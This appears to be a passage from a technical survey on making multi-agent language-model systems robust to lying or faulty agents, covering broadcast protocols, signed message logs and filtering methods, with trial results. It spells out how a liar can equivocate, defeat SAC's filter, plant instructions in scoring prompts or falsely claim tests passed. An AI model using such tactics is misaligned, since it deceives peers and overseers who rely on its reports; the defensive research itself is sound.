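In larger groups, the thresholds can be well below the number of honest agents. In *Order Fairness Evaluation of DAG-based ledgers* (2025), an agent becomes ready after ⌊(n + F)/2⌋ + 1 echoes or F + 1 "ready" messages, and accepts after 2F + 1 "ready" messages. With ten agents and F = 1, an agent would become ready after six echoes or two "ready" messages, and accept after three "ready" messages.

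If all four agents broadcast a vote this way, they exchange 108 messages, compared with 36 reports under two-round relaying. Echoing needs fewer messages than relaying when F is larger. Seven agents with F = 2 need 630 messages against 1,092 reports, and ten agents with F = 3 need 1,890 against 36,090. Ordinary code can send all the echoes, so they need not use any model tokens. *Optimistic Reliable Broadcast in Three Steps* (2026) describes a variant in which agents can accept straight after the echoes if the sender is honest and few enough agents are faulty. Each agent still sends at most one echo and one "ready" message to its peers.

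Relaying is more demanding than echoing, but it always ends with a complete list. With a faulty sender, Bracha's broadcast may never deliver anything, as happened when D stayed silent. Honest agents may also accept a value at different times, so if the group sets a deadline, some may have the value by then while others don't. Echoing prevents honest agents from accepting conflicting versions, but the group still needs an agreement protocol to decide how to handle missing values.

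Echoing does not reduce the number of agents or links needed. *Practical Byzantine Reliable Broadcast on Partially Connected Networks (Extended version)* (2021) adapts it to incomplete networks by sending each proposal, echo and "ready" message along Dolev's disjoint routes, which still requires a connectivity of 2F + 1.

### Logs that hold only one version

A tamper-evident log can stop an agent from issuing two versions. Each message gets a serial number from a small trusted component, such as a hardware counter, that never certifies two different messages under one number. Designers of such components reported that they reduced the number of agents needed to tolerate F faulty ones from 3F + 1 to 2F + 1. Clement and colleagues showed that the component alone does not achieve this reduction when messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive. Signatures alone do not either, but the two together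 do.

Their proofs come down to two situations with three agents, one of them faulty.

- **A counter without signatures.** A honestly sends X to everyone, but its message to C is slow. B tells C that A sent Y. B has not equivocated, because it tells only one story, and C can't check it against anything A signed. C cannot wait for A, which may have crashed, so it accepts Y while A accepts X.
- **Signatures without a counter.** A signs X for C and Y for B, and messages between B and C are slow. Neither can wait for the other, which may have crashed, so they accept different values. They discover the two signatures only after they have decided.

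With both protections, A can't produce a second version and B can't misreport the first. Delays matter because 2F + 1 agents are enough without signatures when messages arrive on time and everyone hears the same channel, as Jaffe and colleagues note. Neither a log nor a trusted counter forces an agent to send its message to everyone, so an agent with a trusted counter can still send its one certified message to some peers and withhold it from others.

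Clement and colleagues give a general method for using the two protections. Every message carries the signed inputs that led to it, and the receiver runs the sender's program on those inputs to check that it gives the same output. They describe the overhead as too high to be practical. The method would also fail for a language agent that samples its answers, because the same inputs could produce a different answer unless the software also recorded each random choice.

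### Shared transcripts and summarising orchestrators

For language agents, the simplest broadcast channel is a transcript that every agent reads and none can edit. An agent that answers before an entry appears will have seen a shorter transcript, so the software should give all agents the same numbered version in each round.

The program that serves the transcript can now show different agents different versions of any author's entry. It could show A an entry in which C votes X and show B one in which C votes Y. The F in the theorems counts only agents, so the designer has to either trust this program or treat it as one more possible fault. The agents cannot outvote the program because all their messages pass through it. Signed entries stop it from inventing votes, but it can still leave some out. To detect omissions, agents can compare hashes of the transcript (short values that change if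 any character changes) over links the program does not control.

Public logs of web security certificates use witnesses to address a similar problem. A witness countersigns a summary of the log only if it is consistent with every earlier summary the witness has seen (Ghosh, 2026, *PCM*). This makes it possible to detect a log that shows different histories to different readers, but does not prevent a log from doing so.

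An orchestrator that writes a separate summary for each worker can equivocate in the same way, either deliberately or because it drops an objection from one summary but not another. To prevent this, the designer can have it write one summary for all the workers or pass on their original messages in full. If the workers sign their messages, the orchestrator can't alter them. It can still withhold them, since a star network has a connectivity of 1 and agreement with signed messages requires at least 2.

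### When an honest agent contradicts itself

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If the software queries an agent separately for each recipient, the agent may equivocate even without a fault or attack. Suppose it answers X 80% of the time and Y 20% of the time. Two recipients would get conflicting answers in 32% of cases. With six recipients, at least two would get conflicting answers in 74% of cases. A real agent's rate depends on the model and the question.

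Recipients can't distinguish such an agent from an equivocator, so it counts toward F. If several members of a group work this way, the number of apparent equivocators could exceed F in some rounds even though nobody is lying. Claude Code's agent teams have this risk because an agent must write to each recipient separately to reach everyone. The fix is to generate the message once, store it, and have ordinary code copy it to every recipient.

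Copying also makes messages easy to compare, because identical messages have identical hashes. Hashes are no longer useful once agents rephrase what they pass on. "I vote for X" and "My answer is X" make the same claim but have different hashes, while two long, nearly identical paragraphs can end in opposite votes. Messages should therefore have structured fields, such as one that identifies the question and one that holds the answer, so that code can compare the answers directly.

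Even structured fields need strict rules. Ghosh found that two common programs can read the same characters differently. One reads the network address 0127.0.0.1 as 87.0.0.1, while the other reads it as 127.0.0.1. Similarly, one program reads the number 1e400 as infinity and another treats it as an error. His protocol fixes a single standard form for each kind of value and treats anything ambiguous as unproven. The hash should also cover the whole message, not just the vote, because an agent could send everyone the same vote with a different argument for each reader.

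### What signed agent protocols prove

Several current protocols sign or log what agents send. Ghosh compares them by what a receiver learns from a successful check.

| Protocol | What a valid check establishes |
|---|---|
| Agent2Agent (A2A) 1.0, Google's messaging standard, with signed Agent Cards | The card's owner signed this description of the agent |
| RFC 9421, a standard for signing web requests | The holder of this key sent this request |
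| ANP, which uses RFC 9421 | The same, and the request is recent and not a repeat |
| AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, for payments | Someone authorised a purchase within stated limits and until a stated time |
| SCITT, a standard for supply-chain logs | A log registered this signed statement |
| Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), Ghosh's protocol | Someone other than the agent recorded that an event took place |

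None of the first five lets the receiver determine whether an agent's report of its own work is true. An agent that falsely claims "the tests passed" can sign the claim with its own key, and the signature will be valid.

PCM, published in October 2026, backs an agent's claims with records that the agent cannot write. A separate service, the signer, holds all the keys and records the agent's tool calls in an append-only log. For important calls, another program runs the tool and reports the result. When the agent claims, for example, that the tests passed, its message includes the matching log records, and the receiver checks them against keys it already trusts. The receiver then marks each claim as proven, failed or unproven, and never marks one as proven on the agent's word alone.

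Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from runs with real test suites, web requests, file writes and human approvals. Of the 712 messages that contained lies, PCM accepted 10, rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. In all 10, the sender cited a test that had passed before the code changed but now failed. Plain A2A accepted all 712, and models of six deployed protocols accepted between 504 and 712. Most of these protocols were not designed to verify such claims, so the comparison shows what they leave unchecked more than how well they serve their intended purposes. Ghosh designed both PCM and the test, so other kinds of lies might get through more often. The overhead is modest, at about a millisecond per check and typically 4 to 6 kilobytes for a message with one claim.

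PCM does not stop an agent from sending different votes to different peers. It can prove only four kinds of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a named person approved something, that the agent reached a web host, and that the agent wrote a particular file. A vote such as "The answer is X" is not one of them. Each message also names a single recipient, so an agent can get valid signatures from the signer on both a vote for X addressed to A and a vote for Y addressed to B.

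The log helps only afterwards. The signer should record a hash of each message it signs, but every message has its own recipient and identifier, so even two identical votes have different hashes. An auditor would therefore have to collect the messages themselves from A and B. To catch the contradiction before they decide, A and B have to forward the signed votes to each other and compare the answer fields.

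## Filtering written answers

W-MSR relies on the order of numbers, but language agents more often exchange choices from a list, sets of scores, plans and arguments. For these, the designer has to decide what counts as an acceptable outcome before picking a filter, and that decision changes how many agents the group needs.

### Choosing among unordered options

Suppose five agents are looking for the cause of an outage and number the possible causes: 1 for the database, 2 for the network, 3 for the cache and 4 for the code. Two honest agents answer 1, two other honest agents answer 3, and a liar answers 2. The median is 2, which is within the honest range, but only the liar blamed the network. The numbers are just labels, so a number's position between two others has no meaning.

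A better requirement is that the group must choose an option that at least one honest agent held at the start. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *On the Validity of Consensus*, call this Correct-Proposal Validity, and older papers call the task strong consensus. With two options it costs nothing extra, because if the honest agents disagree, both options have an honest supporter. Neiger (1993), in *Distributed Consensus Revisited*, showed that with more options the group needs more honest agents. Siu, Chin and Yang (1998), in *Reaching strong consensus in the presence of mixed failure types*, give a condition that also covers networks with missing links. For m options and F Byzantine agents, it is

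$$n > \max(m, 3)\,F \quad\text{and}\quad \kappa > 2F.$$

| Options | Agents for F = 1 | Agents for F = 2 | Agents for F = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| 10 | 11 | 21 | 31 |

To see why m matters, suppose mF agents are split into m teams of F, each starting with a different option. If everyone follows the protocol, the group settles on one team's option. The run would have looked the same if that team had consisted of liars who followed the protocol, and then no honest agent would have started with the chosen option.

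With four options and F = 1, four agents are therefore too few. If A blames the database, B the network, C the cache and the liar D the code, relaying gives the honest agents identical lists with one vote for each option. Nothing in the list shows which vote is the liar's, so any rule they apply may pick it. With a fifth agent, at least one of the four options gets two or more votes, and at most one of those comes from the liar. The agents can then take the option with the most votes and break ties in a fixed order. The liar may still decide which option wins, but at least one honest agent will have voted for it.

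The liar in this argument tells everyone the same thing and breaks no rule, so signatures and broadcast channels don't reduce the number of agents needed when there are three or more options, although they do when there are two. Tolerating faulty agents that only fall silent takes fewer agents, because the others can see that their votes are missing. Siu and colleagues' condition requires m more agents for each liar but only one more for each silent agent. With four options, two liars require nine agents, while one liar and one silent agent require six.

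Here m counts every option an agent could name, including those that no agent does name. If agents can write any answer, no group is large enough for the guarantee. A workable substitute is to accept an answer only if at least F + 1 agents on the common list gave it, and otherwise to report that the group has not decided. Ordinary code should match answers that differ only in wording, so that all agents count them the same way.

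Another substitute is to require only that the answer be nearly the honest agents' favourite. *Efficient Player-Optimal Protocols For Strong And Differential Consensus* (2003) defines this as the winner having at most δ fewer honest votes than any other option. Choosing the most popular option on a common list achieves δ = F, because F liars can add at most F votes to a rival. If five honest agents split 3–1–1, two liars can bring one of the weaker options into a tie but cannot put it ahead.

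### Lists of numbers

Agents may also exchange lists of numbers, such as a probability for each suspect or a score on each of several criteria. For lists, the counterpart of the honest range is the honest hull, which contains every weighted average of the honest agents' lists. A list of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a plane, so the hull of two honest agents is the line segment between their points, and the hull of three is a triangle.

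Filtering each number separately can put the group's result outside the hull. *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) gives an example with three honest agents, whose lists are the first three rows here. The liar's zeros are one way to produce such a result.

| | Database | Network | Cache | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| B | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1 |
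| C | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Liar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average after dropping the highest and lowest in each column | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Each entry in the last row is within the honest range for its column. But the three probabilities add up to 1/2, so the row cannot be a weighted average of lists that each add up to 1. Running W-MSR on each column gives the same result. A moves to 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 in the first round, and if the liar keeps sending zeros, all three honest agents approach 1/6 in every column.

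For lists of d numbers in an all-to-all network, Vaidya and Garg prove that exact agreement inside the honest hull is possible if and only if

$$n \ge \max\big(3F+1,\ (d+1)F+1\big).$$

If four agents' lists of three numbers are the corners of a tetrahedron, no outcome is safe. Any one of the agents may be the liar, so a safe outcome has to be in the hull of every set of three, and no point lies on all four faces of a tetrahedron. With five agents, Tverberg's theorem guarantees that some point lies in the hull of every set of four. The agents relay their lists until they all hold the same five, then use linear programming to find such a point, with a fixed rule for choosing one if there are several.

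| Numbers in each list (d) | Agents for F = 1 | Agents for F = 2 | Agents for F = 1 with simple repeated averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 13 | 8 |
| 768 | 770 | 1,539 | 771 |

The last column follows from Vaidya and Garg's bound of (d+2)F + 1 for protocols as simple in structure as W-MSR. The last row shows why the method doesn't suit embeddings, the lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that software uses to represent the meaning of a text. Even if a group had enough members, the method would give them a point in the honest hull, not a text. They would then have to choose the written answer closest to that point, which could be the liar's.

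A constraint on the lists can lower d. If three probabilities must add up to 1, only two can vary freely, so four agents are enough in the example above, provided the software replaces any list that breaks the constraint with a fixed valid one. Missing links are harder to handle. *Iterative Byzantine Vector Consensus in Incomplete Graphs* (2013) gives a necessary condition on the network and a sufficient one, but the two differ when d is more than 1, so it gives no exact test like the robustness test for single numbers.

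### Confidence reported by the author

Written answers can't be sorted directly, so several published methods give each one a quality score that agents can sort by. How well the filtering works depends largely on who assigns the score.

In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, the 2026 conference version of their study, Zheng and colleagues filter answers by the confidence of the agents that wrote them. In their method, CP-WBFT, each agent first adopts the answer of any neighbour that is more confident than itself. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and breaks ties by the number of supporters. If two agents give the answer 1 with confidence 0.40 and 0.60, and a third gives 2 with confidence 0.80, the group chooses 2. Because the rule averages confidence instead of adding it up, a single very confident agent can outweigh any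 number of moderately confident ones.

Zheng and colleagues obtain the confidence in two ways. They either ask the model for a number between 0 and 1 along with its answer, or average the model's internal activations over the answer and have a small classifier estimate from them whether the answer is right. They tested both methods with six "Byzantine" agents out of seven, on ten maths problems and ten safety questions chosen so that a strong model would do well and a weaker one badly. In an all-to-all network, the classifier raised average accuracy from 14% (one agent in seven) to 100% on both sets. Asking for a number raised it from 70% to 90% on the maths problems and from 26% to 30% on the safety questions.

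The six Byzantine agents were weaker models that answered as well as they could, so the experiment tested incompetence more than lying. A lying agent can report a confidence of 1 for any answer. The classifier is harder to fool, but only if trusted software runs every agent's model and reads its activations, which another company would not normally allow on its own server. The classifiers were about 85% accurate on maths answers and 93–95% accurate on safety answers.

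### Scores from a panel

In DecentLLMs, which Jo and Park (2025) describe in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, worker agents answer the question independently. Evaluator agents then score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts and whether it follows the instructions. Both groups send their messages by reliable broadcast, so a dishonest agent cannot show different answers or scores to different evaluators.

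For each answer, the evaluators combine their lists of five scores by taking the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the lists. For single numbers, this is the ordinary median. The answer with the highest combined score wins. As long as most evaluators are honest, the others cannot move the geometric median arbitrarily far from the honest lists. This guarantee is weaker than staying in the honest hull, but it holds with more liars. With nine evaluators and five scores, Vaidya and Garg's bound allows one liar, while the geometric median allows four because it needs only an honest majority.

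Jo and Park tested the method on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and it chose the correct answer to 71. They compared this with 64 for a two-thirds vote and 50 for a majority vote on a leader's proposal. However, they did not run those votes, but assumed the leader would propose the answer about a third or half way down the evaluators' ranking. The comparison therefore mainly shows that highly ranked answers were right more often than those ranked near the middle.

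They also took one question with eight honest evaluators and added dishonest ones that gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to the rest. A correct answer won with up to six dishonest evaluators, but the bad answer won with seven, which is still a minority of the fifteen. So a bounded error in the scores was not enough to keep the ranking correct.

The honest evaluators were not very reliable either. In the same example, a wrong answer got a combined score of 83, while correct answers got 80 and 56. The evaluators included some of the strongest models of 2025, and the workers were much smaller. The dishonest workers inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random. A plausible wrong answer from a model as capable as the evaluators would be harder to detect.

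### Scores from each reader

Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), the method of Lee and colleagues, stays closest to W-MSR. Each agent writes an answer and scores it between 0 and 1. In every round, it then

1. sends its answer to its neighbours and collects theirs;
2. scores each neighbour's answer by solving the problem itself and comparing;
3. discards the F lowest-scoring answers among those it scores strictly below its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F;
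4. rewrites its answer after reading the remaining ones with their scores, and scores the result.

Suppose F = 3, and an agent scores its own answer at 0.7 and its neighbours' answers at 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. It discards the last three and reads only the one it scored 0.9. Under its instructions, it should prefer answers with high scores but keep its own if it believes that is correct.

No agent relies on what another says about itself, so an inflated claim of confidence has no effect. The filter partly resembles W-MSR, but the convergence proof for W-MSR does not carry over, for three reasons. First, the filter discards only the lowest-scoring answers, because a high score is not suspicious in itself, so a wrong answer that convinces the agent reading it will pass. Second, two agents may score the same answer differently, so they have no common ranking. Third, a model's rewriting is not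 a weighted average, so nothing ensures that the new answer is at least as good as the worst one the agent read.

SAC also needs many model calls. Lee and colleagues count n(1 + 2T) calls for n agents and T rounds, so seven agents need 91 calls for six rounds, compared with seven for a single vote. The scoring step also puts a liar's text into the scoring agent's prompt, where hidden instructions might influence the score. Because the agent scores all its neighbours' answers in one prompt, those instructions might also influence the scores of honest answers. Lee and colleagues did not test such an attack.

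### How SAC performed

Lee and colleagues ran six rounds on three networks of seven agents: one with the fewest links possible for its level of robustness, an all-to-all network and a random one. Most tests used four strong agents, two weaker ones and one adversary, with F = 3 counting the last three. The table shows the share of problems on which most of the honest agents, including the weak ones, ended with the right answer.

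| Test | Strong / weak model | CP-WBFT: minimal, all-to-all, random | SAC: minimal, all-to-all, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o-mini / GPT-3.5-turbo | 38%, 49%, 42% | 79%, 78%, 78% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B / Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50%, 47%, 50% | 73%, 75%, 73% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking / Qwen3-4B | 0%, 0%, 0% | 83%, 77%, 80% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6-sol / none | 10%, 10%, not run | 93.3%, 93.3%, not run |

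MATH is a collection of competition problems, and AIME and HMMT are American mathematics contests. On HMMT-25 there were three adversaries and no weak agents.

The gap between the methods is large, but most of it comes from the failure of CP-WBFT. The adversaries reported a confidence of 1, exactly the lie that CP-WBFT cannot handle. A more demanding comparison is with the same agents before they exchanged any messages. These are the figures for the all-to-all network under SAC:

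| Test | Strong agents, before and after | Weak agents, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | 81%, 78% | 26%, 34% |
| MATH-500 | 68%, 72% | 42%, 55% |
| AIME 2025 | 74%, 67% | 67%, 72% |
| HMMT-25 | 100%, 93% | none |

The weak agents gained in every test that included them, but the strong agents gained only on MATH-500. On HMMT-25, all four honest agents had solved every problem before exchanging any messages. They would have kept a perfect score by ignoring one another, and in the all-to-all network a plain majority vote would also have been right every time. With SAC, the honest majority was wrong on 6.7% of the problems. Lee and colleagues do not report how a vote on the first answers would have performed in the other tests, so their results don't show whether six rounds of filtering worked better than a single vote.

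Accuracy did not always settle either. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the strong agents in the minimal network began at 80%. Their accuracy after each of the six rounds was 65%, 77%, 68%, 76%, 67% and 75%. Final accuracy would have been eight percentage points lower if the agents had stopped one round earlier.

The tests also provide little evidence about sparse networks. The required robustness, F + 1, is 4 here, and a network of seven agents needs at least 18 of the 21 possible links to reach it, so all three networks were nearly complete. In a further test with nine agents, the honest majority was right on 87–90% of thirty MATH problems, but those networks were also dense.

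The adversary was also weak. It sent every neighbour the same stored answer, which a weak model had written for a different question, so a competent reader can easily reject it. None of the adversaries in these experiments told different neighbours different things.

### What (F+1)-robustness guarantees for SAC

Lee and colleagues recommend (F+1)-robust networks for SAC and support this with two properties. The first is that if a reliable agent has at most F Byzantine neighbours, every answer it keeps has a score at least as high as the lowest score it gives to any reliable agent's answer. This is correct, because a worse answer could survive only if the agent discarded F others that scored no higher, and all F + 1 would have to come from Byzantine neighbours.

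However, the guarantee is weak because it depends on the reader's judgement. If the reader scores a correct answer 0.1 and a liar's answer 0.2, the liar's answer satisfies the guarantee. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and remain wrong.

The second property is that if each agent in an (F+1)-robust network drops up to F incoming links, at least one agent's messages can still reach all the others. This follows from the theorems of LeBlanc and colleagues. Lee and colleagues conclude that "the subgraph induced by reliable agents remains connected", meaning that reliable agents can still reach one another without going through a Byzantine one, but this does not follow, because the only agent whose messages reach everyone may be Byzantine.

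Three fully linked agents are enough to show this. The network is 2-robust, as F = 1 requires. A and B are honest but have different answers, and E lies by sending them both the same plausible wrong answer.

| Reader | Score for its own answer | Score for the other honest answer | Score for E's answer | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | B's answer |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | A's answer |

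Each honest agent has discarded the other's answer and rewrites its own using only the liar's. E's messages still reach everyone, so the theorem holds, but no link remains between A and B. The same can happen in the networks that Lee and colleagues tested. In their all-to-all network, each reliable agent hears from three reliable agents and three Byzantine ones, and with F = 3 it may discard the answers of all three reliable agents.

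The remedy is to require the condition that W-MSR needs against Byzantine agents, which is that the network must still be (F+1)-robust after they are removed. Every (2F+1)-robust network meets this condition. For F = 3, an all-to-all network needs ten agents instead of seven to meet it. When the condition holds, the reliable agents stay connected whichever F links each of them drops. A good answer can then travel between them, but whether the agents along the way adopt it depends on how well they judge it.

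### How seven agents can cope with three liars

SAC's results with seven agents and three liars do not contradict the classical limit of 3F + 1. The impossibility proof relies on an honest agent being unable to tell which of two conflicting stories is true, whereas an agent solving a maths problem can check each answer against the problem.

The theory allows for this. In *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive*, Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) call an agreement problem trivial if some value is always acceptable, so that agents can choose it without communicating. Every other agreement problem requires a number of messages that grows at least as fast as the square of F. In the companion paper on validity, Civit and colleagues prove that 3F or fewer agents can solve only trivial problems if messages can be late for an unknown length of time. A question with one right answer is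 trivial for agents that can all find that answer. They agree because each of them finds it independently, as the four honest agents on HMMT-25 did before they exchanged a message.

The more useful cases are those where agents can recognise a right answer but can't always find one. *Make Every Word Count* (2022) notes that if a decision only has to pass an external check, the group needs only n > F, meaning at least one honest agent. Software tests and proof checkers come close to this, because every honest agent can run the same check and get the same result. A language model's opinion of a proof is a much less reliable check. If the group has to choose between plans with no agreed measure of success, it has no check, and the classical limit applies in full.

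The same reasoning explains the results of Zheng and colleagues, who report that groups of language agents often exceed the classical limit. Their questions had answers that a strong model could recognise, and their faulty agents did not try to deceive anyone.

An equivocator could exploit SAC's filter. Suppose two of four honest agents hold X and two hold Y, and each scores the other answer below its own. Three liars send each honest agent a copy of its own answer. In an all-to-all network with F = 3, each honest agent discards the two honest answers that differ from its own and reads only four copies of its own answer. If the liars had to send X to everyone, an agent that holds Y would receive five copies of X. It could discard only three, so it would still read X before rewriting its answer. Signed relaying would force the liars to be consistent in this way. Bracha's echoes would too,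 but they would need ten agents, and this network has seven.

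## Trials with language agents

In the trials published so far, groups of language agents often fail to agree even when no agent lies. Liars make this worse, and an external filter sometimes restores agreement. Each liar in these trials told every peer the same thing, which is a weaker attack than the one that split the five-agent vote.

### Agreeing on a number

In the game that Berdoz and colleagues designed, each honest agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and the group has to settle on one number. In every round, each agent sends all the others a number and a few sentences of reasoning, then votes on whether to stop. A run ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The result counts as valid agreement only if all honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it.

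The agents ran on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open models, in groups of 4, 8 or 16. Over 600 runs without a liar, the results were:

| Runs without a liar | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt warns of possible liars | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt says everyone is honest | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

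Most failed runs ran out of time. The larger model succeeded four times as often as the smaller one, so these rates are a poor guide to what much stronger models would do. The warning about liars lowered the larger model's success rate by 16 percentage points, even though there were no liars in those runs.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four liars to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, with 25 runs for each number of liars. Even one liar sharply reduced agreement. Again, the honest agents mostly reached the deadline without a result and rarely settled on a bad number. A classical protocol could have guaranteed agreement in the groups with up to three liars, but with four it would have needed thirteen agents, one more than the group had.

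The vote to stop and the wording of the honest agents' prompt may both have added to the stalls. Liars are told that voting to continue is "usually best". With one liar, six of the eight honest agents can end the run without the liar's vote, but with three or four liars all eight must vote to stop. Honest agents are told in one line of their prompt that to win, "ALL agents must propose the SAME value", which a liar can always prevent, and in another that only the honest agents must do so. An honest agent that followed the first line would keep voting to continue. In some runs recorded as failures, the honest agents may therefore have already held the same number.

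As Berdoz and colleagues confirm on their project page, none of these liars could equivocate.

### Trimming the proposals before the model reads them

Anand and Pappas removed the vote to stop. Their agents exchange only numbers, see only the previous round's proposals and play for a fixed number of rounds. The honest agents succeed if they all hold the same number at the end, even if none of them started with it. This is an easier target than in the first game.

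The main trial used fifteen honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, in an all-to-all network with a growing number of liars. It included 30 runs for each number of liars. Some liars were told to propose numbers near 50 and others to propose low numbers, to pull the honest agents toward different numbers. Each liar broadcast its number, so no liar told different peers different things.

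With fifteen honest agents, the 3F + 1 limit allows up to seven liars. The unfiltered agents often failed well below that limit. In a separate set of thirty runs, six liars prevented agreement every time, whether the game lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

Anand and Pappas then put ordinary code between the network and the model. The code sorts the numbers an agent receives, removes the F lowest and F highest, and passes the rest to the model. The model still chooses the next number. Agreement rose to about 100% and stayed there even with more than seven liars.

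The researchers repeated the comparison at several temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is:

| Temperature | Filter | No liars | 2 liars | 4 liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.3 | Yes | not run | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | No | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.5 | Yes | not run | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | No | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | Yes | not run | 100% | 90% |

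They also set F to 6 when there were fewer liars than that, since a designer usually has only an upper bound:

| Filter | No liars | 2 liars | 4 liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| F = 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Setting F too high did no harm here because some honest values always remain after trimming in an all-to-all group of fifteen or more. On sparse networks, it can stop agents from agreeing, as it did for Saulnier and colleagues' robots.

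Each percentage in these two tables comes from only ten runs. Even if all ten succeed, the 95% confidence interval is 72% to 100%. With two liars at the standard temperature of 0.5, the figures for unfiltered agents range from 10% to 70% across sets of runs. This variation is too small to explain the gap between filtered and unfiltered agents, but it may explain the differences between temperatures.

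The liars were also easy to filter out, because they did not know about the filter and proposed the kind of extreme numbers it removes. Anand and Pappas point out that a liar proposing numbers inside the honest range could get past it. The liars' predictable behaviour also explains how the filter could succeed beyond the limit of seven.

Broadcasting may have helped as well. In an all-to-all network without equivocation, every agent receives nearly the same numbers, so after trimming they all have nearly the same short list. With F = 6 and no liars, only two or three of the original numbers remain, so agreeing takes little skill. An equivocator could give each agent a different list, and the trial does not show how well the model would handle that.

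Anand and Pappas also tested a network with some links missing. They checked every possible partition and found that the network meets Vaidya and colleagues' condition for up to four liars but not for five. Without the filter, the agents usually reached agreement when there were up to four liars and did worse when there were more. Adding the filter helped little. Anand and Pappas suggest that the honest majority on this dense network already protected the group enough.

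That explanation is hard to reconcile with their main result. An all-to-all network is at least as robust as any other network of the same size, yet the unfiltered agents did badly on it and the filter helped most there. The number of proposals in the prompt might matter more, because an agent with fewer neighbours has fewer conflicting numbers to weigh. Testing this would take several networks with different numbers of neighbours, and the trial had only one.

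### A game that one defector can spoil

El Mir and colleagues studied cooperation instead of agreement on a number. Four agents play five rounds of a game called Stag Hunt. In each round, every agent first sends a non-binding one-word message and then chooses to hunt stag or hare. If all four choose stag, each earns 10 points. If any agent chooses hare, it earns 3 points and those that chose stag earn nothing.

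Suppose an agent believes that each of the other three players will independently choose stag with probability q. Under these payoffs, stag earns 10q³ points on average and hare earns 3, so stag is the better choice only if q is above about 67%. If one player is certain to choose hare, stag earns nothing, however reliable the other two are. One committed defector therefore rules out group cooperation on any network, so the 0% that El Mir and colleagues report follows from the rules of the game. Byzantine agreement is less demanding because only the honest agents have to match one another.

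Under these payoffs, honest agents do best by hunting hare when a liar always says "stag" and hunts hare. In twenty games with one such liar in the all-to-all network, they chose stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the fifth. They earned an average of 1.5 points per round, half of what they would have earned by always choosing hare. A lying hub in the star network reduced trust more, and the honest agents cooperated least there, which raised their average to 2.6 points.

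After the same betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for the rest of the game, while Qwen and Llama usually kept cooperating. Those that switched earned 2.42 points per round, compared with 0.45 for those that kept cooperating.

The most useful comparison for a network designer comes from games in which no agent lied. In one set, the prompts described who could see whose words. In the other, the software hid the same words without telling the agents. Each entry shows how often agents chose stag in twenty games.

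| Who sees whose words | Prompt describes the limits | Prompt does not mention them |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees every word | 82% | 100% |
| Ring: each sees two neighbours' words | 35% | 100% |
| Star: hub sees all, the rest see only the hub's | 24% | 88% |

Missing information alone cannot explain the collapse in the ring, since agents that lacked the same information without knowing it cooperated every time. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that agents who know some words are hidden start to worry about what the unseen players intend. When they repeated the experiment with two other sets of models, the silent ring again produced 96–100% group cooperation.

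However, the two sets of prompts differed in other ways. The silent version also left out the number of players and the earlier choices of unseen players, and the explicit version added a cue, "Is it safe to cooperate?" Even when everyone could see every word, the explicit prompt produced 82% cooperation and the silent one 100%, so some of the gap in the other two rows probably comes from wording. The trial never combined silent limits with a liar, so it does not show whether hiding the layout would help a group under attack.

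If describing the layout does have a cost, a designer who uses W-MSR can simply leave the layout out of the model's prompt.

The deceptive agent was a short script that sent "stag" to every listener. Its messages contradicted its actions, but every peer received the same message.

### Three filters against a persuasive insider

In *Persuasion from Within* (November 2026), Ju, Sun and colleagues compared W-MSR, CP-WBFT and SAC against the same liar, an insider trained to be persuasive. The insider and three honest agents running Qwen3.5-9B could all hear one another. Four agents is the minimum needed to tolerate one Byzantine agent. In a number game, the honest agents had ten rounds to agree on a single position between 0 and 20. In the other task, they debated multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Each figure comes from 1,000 number games or 1,200 debates.

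| Filter | Games with agreement: no liar | Games with agreement: insider | Debate accuracy: no liar | Debate accuracy: insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 14% | 69% | 25% |
| W-MSR | not applied | 23% | 68% | 46% |
| CP-WBFT | 72% | 14% | 68% | 32% |
| SAC | 25% | 14% | 68% | 37% |

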